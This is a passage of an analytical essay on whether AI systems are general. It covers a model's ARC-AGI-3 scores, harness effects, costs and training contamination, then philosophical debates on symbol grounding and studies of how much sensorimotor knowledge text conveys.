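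The most relevant result for Chollet's definition is the number of actions the model needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels the model, with the provider's harness, needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once machines could finish the games. Instead it found that models tend either to fail to work out a game or, once they have worked it out, to play about as efficiently as people.

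Astra did this by writing notes to itself in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note lists the lengths of some extending arms, and another gives the order in which to extend and retract them. The games draw on gravity, momentum and bouncing, which people know from handling things. Astra has no body and received each frame as text, but it inferred these rules in a few moves. However, the games use simplified physics on a grid, so success at them is little evidence of understanding how a real object slips out of a hand.

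### Where the ability lies

The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps the notes the model has chosen to write. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises the history once that no longer fits.

OpenAI described the effect of these two settings in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the model kept its reasoning and older moves were summarized instead of dropped, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

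TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. But the title's conclusion goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same aids in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. The aids alone are therefore not enough to produce a high score, and most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the models.

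It also matters whose knowledge a harness contains. Researchers at Duke University built one by hand for a few of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with this harness and zero without it, but on another game it scored zero either way. The researchers had built their own understanding of certain games into the harness, and it didn't transfer to the other game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Retained reasoning is acceptable by this standard because it adds no knowledge of the games.

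Memory is part of a person's intelligence, and people taking a test keep their train of thought from one move to the next. By that standard, the provider's harness is fairer for a comparison with people. The 62.7% is still informative because it shows that Astra does considerably worse when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, should be able to solve the games even under those conditions.

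The foundation took the Duke result to show that reading the grid does not hold models back, since the right strategy was enough to win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, determines success on ARC-AGI-3. People see a coloured picture while a model gets rows of numbers, so some of the early failures may have been due more to the format than to learning.

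### Cost and preparation

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so Astra cost about twenty times as much per game as a successful person. If we count only the electricity a brain would use, the human cost falls to less than a tenth of a cent, but this is hardly a fair comparison because Astra's price also has to cover computers and staff.

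Chollet's measure leaves such costs out. His 2019 paper mentions that a definition might also include efficiency in computation, time and energy, but the formula counts only information. ARC Prize is stricter in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Astra used moves more efficiently than people but was much less efficient with money. Its spending didn't simply rise with its ability, though. In the standard harness, its best run cost $26,098, while a run with reasoning turned off cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, so some of the money went on unproductive attempts.

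Earlier training is a more serious problem, because the count of actions covers only one of the two terms in Chollet's denominator. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is correct only if the players start with similar priors, which is why Chollet recommended comparing only systems that do. A model that had practised on a million similar games could need very few moves in the next one and still be a poor learner by his measure.

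There is some evidence of such practice. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the standard ARC colour code, though the test never mentioned it. The foundation believes that the leading models had seen many ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A company could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times.

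Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says these results are consistent with training on data from the genre, but his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

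Such training would mean that the scores measure skill at a genre as well as the ability to learn. They would still have value, because the private games have mechanics that are mostly absent from the public ones, so a system can't win them from memory. A person who had played hundreds of puzzle games would also have an advantage over a newcomer. A model's first result on a new kind of test is better evidence of generality than later models' results on the same test. By that standard the record is less impressive. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both older versions of ARC but 7.8% on the third, although the harness accounts for part of the drop.

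ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Three ways of learning

Current AI systems learn during training, within a single session and, to a limited extent, from one session to the next. Whether they learn efficiently depends on the kind of learning.

AI training is extremely inefficient by human standards. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the strategy game StarCraft II as well as the best players. AlphaStar first imitated many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The post compares this with a generous estimate of 23 years of practice for a human professional. By that estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500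 times faster.

A rough comparison for language gives a similar ratio. According to the post, an LLM's training data includes millions of books. One million books of 80,000 words contain 80 billion words. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear 73 million in ten years, about a thousandth as many, and would speak fluently long before the end. This count leaves out the sights, sounds, touch and replies from other people that the child also gets. But the model learns far more than a ten-year-old knows, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Much of its training text isn't needed for what the child can do, so the ratio overstates the difference in the data needed for any one skill.

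The claim that AI learns thousands of times more slowly than people is true of training but not of all learning in use. Astra's parameters did not change while it played, so everything it learned about a game was in its notes and retained reasoning. Measured by the number of actions it took, it learned faster than most people who finished the same level. This ability is fairly recent. The foundation says that LLMs without a reasoning stage still do poorly even on the original ARC puzzles, which adults typically solve in half a minute, and that models made real progress only when they began to reason at length before answering.

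People also keep what they learn. Some top StarCraft players have conjectured that AlphaStar's results stopped improving because so few players were at its level that the same people met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar did not change. The post argues that a program may win a five-game match in one sitting and still lose a hundred-game series spread over a month.

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience without losing earlier skills. The usual substitute in 2026 is text, such as the persistent notes and small software libraries that Astra wrote for each game in one set-up ARC Prize tried. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had agents write manuals that others could read, and the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% with manuals by GPT-5.6. This score does not measure generality,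 since anyone can study the public games, and reading a manual for a game is a little like following a walkthrough. The result does show that what one model learns in a session can outlast the session and help a different model.

Notes can replace only some kinds of lasting learning. A new employee could write down which client dislikes phone calls, and so could a model, but she could not write down everything that makes her a better negotiator after a hundred negotiations. In a model, that sort of improvement would seem to require changes to the network itself. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition made such changes on a small scale with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the few examples in the puzzle at hand. Doing this over months of varied work is much harder, because new training tends to damage a network's existing abilities. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for this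 longer-term learning, because every game is new to the system.

### Fixed skills and inherited ones

The forum post, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", uses these facts to argue more broadly that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data. Current systems learned their many skills slowly, and more training can't make up for this because many skills have left too few records to learn from. Psychotherapy is one of its examples, since almost all sessions are kept private. Circumstances also change, so a system that needs thousands of times more data than a person will always be behind.

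The post's claim that no LLM had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field has dated quickly. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The post's prediction that AI systems would be unprepared for a change in the rules also fits badly with Astra's results on games it had never seen. But in those games, it is clear to the player when a level is complete. The foundation's paper argues that current models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers. Psychotherapy and much of management and diplomacy have no such check, so the sceptical argument is still plausible there.

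A common reply is that the comparison leaves out human evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped a baby's brain to learn quickly, much as pre-training enables a model to learn quickly within a session. Chollet partly agrees. He holds that innate assumptions are the source of people's efficiency, and his measure counts innate knowledge as priors.

He also gives a reason to think that people inherit little of their knowledge. Evolution can encode only very limited information in the genes. It can record only features of the world that affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time. Objects and agents meet those conditions, but algebra and StarCraft do not. Other primates share most of this core knowledge, so it can't by itself explain why people learn algebra and chimpanzees don't.

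Evolution also shaped the way people learn, but Chollet does not count that against them, because he regards good learning strategies as intelligence itself rather than as priors to subtract from it. If he is right, the same rule should apply to machines. Whatever pre-training contributes to a model's way of learning should count in its favour, however much text it took, and only what it contributes about the task itself should count as a prior. Chollet admits that the boundary between the two is blurred even for people. Evolution gave people almost no knowledge of StarCraft, but it is hard to tell how much a model's training taught it about a new grid game, because companies mostly keep their training data private.

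## What it means for a system to be grounded

GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in a few moves, though it has never had a body. A defender of the argument from missing contact can accept this and still hold premise 3, that current systems lack contact with the physical world, because the premise is about what connects a system's words and internal states to things. Researchers call this connection grounding, a term they use in at least five senses. Current systems are grounded in some of these senses but not others.

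### The dictionary and the Chinese room

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of characters and finds only other strings to look up, without learning what any of them means. An English speaker might eventually decipher the dictionary, because she already knows a language and what people tend to talk about. Someone with no first language would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought that a computer manipulating symbols by rules was in the same position.

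A dictionary that defines "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot", and "warm" as "between hot and cold" can't help a reader who knows none of these words. If she has learned "hot" by touching a stove, she can work out "cold" and then "warm". For a real dictionary, Harnad (2023) estimates in *Vector Grounding?* that a person must learn around 1,000 words in some such direct way before definitions can supply the rest. The problem affects only words that have referents, the things in the world that words stand for. "If" has no referent, but Harnad estimates in *Language Writ Large* that at least 95% of words do.

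The problem grew out of the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with detailed rule books. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce sensible answers. They think someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

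Searle argues that a program can't produce understanding, while Harnad uses the dictionary to identify one thing that is missing and asks how to supply it. The difference matters most for robots. An early reply to Searle put the room inside the head of a robot with cameras and moving limbs. According to *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024), philosophers generally agree that this doesn't help, because the camera signals would reach Searle as more symbols that he couldn't read. Bakshi makes a similar complaint that images reach a model as one more set of statistical codes.

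Harnad disagrees with Searle about robots. Searle can carry out every step of a program himself, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, running the program isn't enough to produce understanding. But he can't become a robot by following rules, because sensing and grasping are physical processes and not just computations. Harnad therefore proposes a harder version of the Turing test, in which a machine must also deal with physical things as a person does. He thinks only a machine that passed it would have grounded words.

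### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Harnad's problem to language models in 2020. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training on text gives a model only the form of language, the marks or sounds that anyone can observe.
2. Meaning is a relation between this form and something outside language, such as the objects that words stand for and what a speaker intends to convey.
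3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.
4. Therefore a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the third premise with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. One day a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on how to use them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would give itself away, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

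The bear example is a poor test of meaning. Gubelmann cites the reply that most people wouldn't know how to fight off a bear with sticks either, yet nobody denies that they understand the word. He adds two islanders, experts who talk only about defending themselves against bears. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could advise A well without ever having seen a stick. On this version, the first octopus failed because it hadn't heard the relevant conversations. Current systems are more like the second octopus, because their training text covers bears and nearly everything else.

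Bender and Koller could answer that the second octopus gives good advice without understanding it. The argument would then no longer be about which tasks the octopus would fail. Gubelmann offers a test for distinguishing practical shortcomings from purely philosophical problems. Only the practical shortcomings would remain if theorists changed their minds about the nature of meaning.

Another objection is that the first premise treats the form of language as though the world had no part in producing it, when people usually write "the stick broke" because a stick broke. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that text "bears the world's imprint" because its writers live in the world. Some of this imprint is in the arrangement of words. For example, people tend to tell events in the order they happened and to put words for closely related things near each other.

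Suppose someone finds an old farm log that marks each day over thirty years with one of two unknown signs. She notices that one sign comes in runs and is more common in winter. She has learned something about the world from form alone, but she can't tell whether the sign means that it rained or that the cows stayed indoors. If the farmer used the sign to record rain, it was about rain whether or not she could work that out. Similarly, the patterns that the world leaves in text give a model information about how things are arranged. Whether they also make the model's own states *about* those things depends on what it takes for a state to be about something.

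### Five senses of "grounding"

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers mean by the word:

- Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. The word "Paris" has it, and so does a map of Paris, since both are about the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to perceptions and movements. A player's concept of football may be bound up with the look of a pitch, the movement of kicking and the sound of the ball.
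- Relational grounding connects words to other words. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried men gets part of the meaning of "bachelor" from "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing, as when one of them asks the other to repeat a garbled remark.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, compared a patient's symptoms with a collection of medical facts and rules.

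They argue that only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds connect it to another representation, which needs grounding just as much. An image of a dog inside a system, for example, is no more *about* dogs than the word "dog" is until something makes it so. They allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences that people draw with them. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

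### Reference without senses or a body

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. In it Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an LLM's internal states can be about things in the world, independently of what its users read into them. They take two conditions from mainstream philosophical theories of how brain states represent things:

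1. The state must carry information about the thing, through a chain of causes that may be long and indirect.
2. Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information, which gives the state the function of carrying it.

The first condition is easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, and every effect carries information about its cause in this way. If this were enough, representations would be everywhere, and we couldn't explain mistakes, since a state that only responds to its causes can't get anything wrong. The second condition allows for error. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges helped animals act. When certain optical illusions make these neurons respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene because they are failing at their function,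 much as a heart fails when it stops pumping blood.

LLMs meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with most people's knowledge of enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near it, but people can think and talk about it because they have heard or read about it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who handled it. An LLM is another link in such a chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede, however, that an LLM depends on people's reports for everything, which makes it substantially different from any animal.

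The second condition is harder to meet, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can meet it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pre-training rewards a model for correctly predicting a sentence even if the sentence is false, whereas human raters mark down false answers. Suppose a model sometimes names Sydney as the capital of Australia and sometimes Canberra. The raters prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, so training strengthens whatever internal states helped to produce that answer. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, those states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about Australia, and a later answer of "Sydney" is a mistake about the country, not just an unlikely string of words. A model can make many such mistakes and still be grounded, because grounding depends on its states having this function, not on how reliably the model performs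 it.

The argument doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm. It applies equally to direct preference optimisation, which some developers use to raise the probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model. Helpfulness can play the same role as accuracy, since whether a recipe helped depends on how the dish turned out.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that pre-training is what makes LLMs impressive, so fine-tuning is too marginal to make their states about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states represent things doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Simple animals have states that represent things, and a complicated system might produce remarkable output without having any. The objection is also somewhat weaker now than it was in 2024, because fine-tuning contributes much more to what the models can do.

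They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. Suppose a room can be in 100 states, and the same 1,000 phrasings can describe any of them. A model could memorise all 100,000 descriptions, or it could track which state the text describes and learn the phrasings separately, which leaves only 1,100 things to learn. Training to predict text therefore favours internal states that track the situation the text describes.

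Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves and found internal states that encoded whether each square was empty, held the player's own piece or held the opponent's. When they altered a state so that an opponent's piece counted as the player's own, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. But Othello has exact rules and a small, fixed set of pieces and squares, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to hold only in limited domains like this. The argument gives much less reason to think that pre-training alone produces internal states about dogs.

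The theory has an especially strange consequence for an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match a trained model's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the trained model's states would be about the world and the untrained network's would not, because the untrained network has no training history. Yet the two would give the same answer to every question. Referential grounding, as they define it, is therefore not an ability, and no test could show that a system lacks it.

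### Harnad's reply

Harnad responded to the first version of the paper in June 2023, after skimming it, and said that it missed his point. He agrees that people learn most words indirectly, through other words. But he argues that some words must be grounded directly, which for him means being able to recognise and handle the things they stand for. People blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them, but only because they already understand enough words through their own touch, hearing and movement. He says an LLM has no directly grounded words to start from, so its words mean something only to its users.

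The circle of definitions shows that words can't get their meaning only from other words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim otherwise. In their account, the chain leaves language and reaches real apples through the senses of the people who wrote about apples. Harnad needs the further claim that the chain must pass through the system's own senses, which the circle alone doesn't prove. His reason is that the words must mean something *to* the system, which is a question about understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave understanding aside and point out that neurons that represent edges don't understand edges.

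They also use "sensorimotor grounding" to mean something narrower than Harnad's direct grounding. They reject it as a solution because it connects a word only to an image inside the system. Direct grounding is a capacity to deal with the apple itself, so it already includes a connection to the world, and their criticism doesn't refute it.

The dispute raises the question of what referential grounding is worth without understanding, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asked in response to the original version of the paper. Grounding is worth something, because if an LLM's states are about the world, then its false statements are literally errors, and it makes sense to look inside the model for the state responsible. But the standard for grounding is low. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, mentions industrial controllers that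 keep machines at a set speed or temperature. Engineers also tune these controllers' internal states to guide successful behaviour. It is hard to see how the theory could exclude even a thermostat, whose metal strip bends with the temperature and was put there because it does. Some philosophers readily accept that a thermostat represents temperature, but on that view it is not very impressive that an LLM meets the same conditions.

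### What the training selects for

Training may also fail to give a model's states the function of tracking the *world*. Raters reward answers they believe, so training may select for states that track raters' beliefs instead. Suppose raters are right about 95% of the facts they judge. In the other 5% of cases, they reward a false answer, and the model gets better at giving it. "This state tracks what people think about Australia" is then a better description of what training strengthened than "this state tracks Australia".

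The same could be said of a schoolgirl who earns marks on her history essays by agreeing with her teacher, yet her beliefs are still about Napoleon. Similar puzzles arise for animals, such as whether a frog's visual system represents flies or just small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided if a theory of representation is meant to explain behaviour scientifically rather than settle metaphysical questions. They also suggest that a model's states may divide up the world in "alien" ways that match no human concept. If so, a state may be about the world without being about exactly what we mean by "Australia".

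The doubt is weaker when the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as in reinforcement learning from checkable answers. That training should produce states with firmer functions than training on ratings does. But these functions concern programs and calculations, and a text-only model still depends on people's judgement about things like dogs and fires.

Adding images to a model's training doesn't necessarily ground its words. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, as a poor candidate for referential grounding, because its training sets no standard of success beyond the matching. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) argues more generally that lining up a model's word vectors with its image vectors doesn't ground the words, since resemblance between two structures doesn't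 make one refer to the other. A map of one housing estate, for example, isn't a map of a second estate just because both were built to the same plan.

The verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with the argument from pre-training. If training a model to predict lists of moves favours states that track a game board, then training one to match thousands of varied dog photographs with captions should favour states that track dogs. Either the argument applies to both cases, or the case for grounding through prediction is weaker than the Othello example suggests.

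### Whether there is a problem to solve

Gubelmann thinks that all this effort is unnecessary because the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to LLMs. He traces the problem to two theories. One is that people think in a private mental code. Since nobody consciously uses such a code, it is mysterious how its symbols could mean anything. The other is that words get their meaning by being paired with objects. He prefers a pragmatic theory, in which meaning comes from the norms that govern how a community uses its sentences. English speakers have rules for when to say "This is a dog" but none for "tkr br drkg", so only the first means something. These norms leave patterns in what people write, and an LLM can infer the norms from those patterns. He sees no reason to treat the vectors inside the model as symbols, so he thinks they don't need grounding.

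The last step depends on outdated evidence. Psychologists and philosophers posit a mental code to explain how people can produce endless new sentences and reason systematically. Gubelmann wrote in 2024 that there was no solid evidence that LLMs could do either, and he accepted that strong reasons to posit such a code in LLMs would reopen the question. Models have since earned gold-medal scores on new olympiad problems, which is difficult without some systematic reasoning. This removes one of his reasons for dismissing the idea, though it doesn't show that LLMs use such a code.

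Some of these norms also involve things outside text. Part of knowing how to use "this is a dog" is being able to say it when a dog is present and not when a cat is. A text-only model can follow the norms that connect "dog" with "animal" and "bark", but not this one. So the pragmatic theory may well explain how words can mean anything, but there is still a practical difference between a system that can pick out dogs and one that can only talk about them.

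### Reference through a speech community

Some philosophers, called externalists, think that words can refer without any help from what goes on inside the speaker. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) applies externalism to language models. As Gubelmann summarises the argument, models' words are connected to real things through the history of the text they learn from. Ants that happened to trace "Paris" in the sand would not be referring to Paris, because their marks would have no such history.

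The causal chain is the same one that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on for uranium, but here it has to explain only what the words refer to, so there is no need to show that training selected particular internal states. We learn little about the model from this conclusion, though, because the word "Paris" on a photocopy also refers to Paris, and the photocopier isn't the reason it does.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) offers a way to distinguish an LLM from a photocopier. On its account, any reference an LLM has is derivative, because it always comes from people's dealings with the world, which have left traces in language. But training turns those traces into stable structures inside the model, which a photocopier lacks. Researchers can detect some of these structures, alter them and see the output change.

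The speech community also can't explain what every expression used by current systems refers to. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games used shorthand whose meaning no community had settled. If a note about the length of an extending arm referred to that arm, it did so because Astra had moved the arm and used the note to plan its next moves. The reference would then come from the system's own actions, although only on a simulated grid.

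### Three kinds of system compared

A body affects a system's referential grounding only if it changes what the system learns. In SayCan, a robot from 2022, an LLM broke spoken instructions into steps and separate software carried them out. The robot's successes and failures never altered the LLM, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting it to the robot did not change what its internal states were about. Newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from camera images, joint positions and movements together, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot get the right result.

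Much of a robot's experience is second-hand. A model trained to copy a demonstration succeeds by matching what the demonstrator did, and a model trained in simulation acts on simulated objects. Success in training depends on how real objects behave only when the robot practices with them.

The table rates a chatbot trained on text and refined with ratings, an assistant that also takes in images and uses tools, and a robot whose model learned from camera images and movements. The ratings for referential grounding assume that Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is correct.

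| Sense | Text-only model | Assistant with images and tools | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | Moderate: through writers and raters | Moderate to strong: running code also tests its output directly | Moderate to strong: strongest for objects it has learned to handle |
| Sensorimotor | None | Weak: links words to recorded images, but moves nothing physical | Moderate: links words to sight, movement and sometimes touch, for a narrow range of tasks |
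| Relational | Strong | Strong | Strong if it contains a language model |
| Communicative | Moderate: can ask what a user means, but normally forgets the answer after the session | Moderate: can also use a shared picture or file, and sometimes saved notes | Moderate: can also show by its movements which object it took an instruction to mean |
| Epistemic | Moderate: has only what training stored in its parameters | Strong: can search the web and consult documents | Depends on what its developers connect it to |

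Only the sensorimotor row supports premise 3. The premise is true of text-only models and largely true of assistants, which see scenes that someone else recorded and act on software. It is false of robots, although their contact with physical things is still much more limited than a small child's. The argument from missing contact therefore works only if premise 2 is specifically about sensorimotor grounding, so that a system's generality depends on whether it has seen and handled things for itself.

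## How much of the physical world language carries

A text-only model has never seen or touched a stove, but it learns from the writing of millions of people who have. If writing preserves most of what those people know about physical things, a model loses little by lacking sensorimotor grounding. If writing leaves a lot out, models that learn from it should do worst on subjects such as how things feel, smell and move.

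### Why word use follows the world

People write about things that occur together in the world, so the words for those things occur together in text. A travel writer who mentions Marseille is likely to mention Toulon and the sea, and unlikely to mention reindeer. These patterns give information about where Marseille is, even if nobody states its location.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured such traces for the calendar. They found that the time between two months largely determines how often the months appear near each other in text:

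$$P_{ij} = P_i \, P_j \, C(d_{ij})$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the two words, $P_{ij}$ is how frequently they appear together, and $C$ is a factor that depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between them. Suppose $C$ is 3 for neighbouring months and 0.5 for months half a year apart. "March" and "April" then appear together three times as often as they would by chance, and so do "December" and "January". "March" and "September" appear together half as often as they would by chance.

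A program that learns from such counts gives similar vectors to words that appear near similar words. Each month's vector must be close to those of the months before and after it and far from that of the month half a year away, and arranging all twelve in a circle achieves this. Karkada and colleagues found the circle both in simple word vectors computed from Wikipedia and in the internal states of an LLM. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the season's effect on many other words. "January" and "February" both occur near "snow", for example, so their vectors stay close even if the two months never appear in the same sentence.

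Language also carries traces of geography. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word use, as Barenholtz recounts in *World Properties without World Models* (2026). Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry this information. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue. Together, these words give a rough idea of a place's longitude.

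The method works for imaginary places too. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2012 paper by Louwerse and Benesh whose title states that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Nobody has perceived Middle-earth, so text carries the arrangement its writer had in mind. For real cities, that arrangement is mostly accurate because the writers or their sources had been there.

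Colour is a harder case, because it seems to be something a person has to see. Abdou and Kulmizev (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the vectors that text-trained models give to colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. A model can therefore place "red" nearer to "orange" than to "blue" without having seen any of them. It still couldn't pick a red pencil out of a box, because it has learned only how red relates to other colours.

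### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Months, cities and colours are small, orderly sets, but in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested about 4,442 ordinary words, from "flower" to "justice". They took ratings that thousands of people had given these words in two earlier projects, and had four models rate the same words. Seven scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is, had no direct link to the senses. Six concerned perception, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned action with different parts of the body.

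The models at first replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so Xu and colleagues changed the question to how much "human beings" experience each thing. The test therefore measures knowledge about people's experience, which text could convey.

They then tested whether a model's ratings were as similar to one person's ratings as two people's ratings are to each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model fell short of this standard.

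| Model | Not tied to the senses (7 scales) | Sensory (6 scales) | Motor (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

This standard is more lenient than it looks, because individuals often disagree. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, and each person's ratings consist of a shared part plus random personal variation. The average of many people's ratings then correlates with each individual's ratings at $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. A model that correlates with that average at only 0.6 will correlate with individuals at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is as well as people correlate with one another. A model that fails to meet this standard has therefore missed much of what people share.

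Sample size doesn't explain the pattern either. The comparison between people used 22,730 pairs for each scale not tied to the senses, but only 105 for each sensory scale and 196 for each motor scale. Smaller samples make a shortfall harder to detect, which should have helped the models pass on the sensory and motor scales, but they passed less often on those.

All four models are old, and Xu and colleagues collected the ratings from OpenAI's models in mid-2023. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, was the only one to pass on any sensory or motor scale. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for use of the hand and arm, so even then one model had captured a fair amount of information about touch and handling.

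Training on images seems to have helped. Developers trained GPT-4 and Gemini on both images and text, but GPT-3.5 and PaLM only on text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in that advantage, compared with 26% for Gemini's advantage over PaLM. The benefit extended to touch, because people often know by touch the things they know by sight. But images can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Gemini passed no sensory scale despite being trained on images.

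The models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Better records would close the gap only if the first explanation is correct.

A later experiment gives some support to the first. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 English words. They compared how the model and people arrange words by these ratings, for instance whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version fine-tuned only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English words, even on movement, where its correlation rose from 0.11 to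 0.35. Both gains came from fine-tuning on ratings that people had written down, without input from a camera or a robotic hand.

However, the fine-tuning may have taught the model mainly how to fill in a particular rating scale. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a question-and-answer task about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved. If fine-tuning had given the model a better concept of roughness, for example, we would expect the benefit to appear in both formats.

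### What comes to mind and what comes on request

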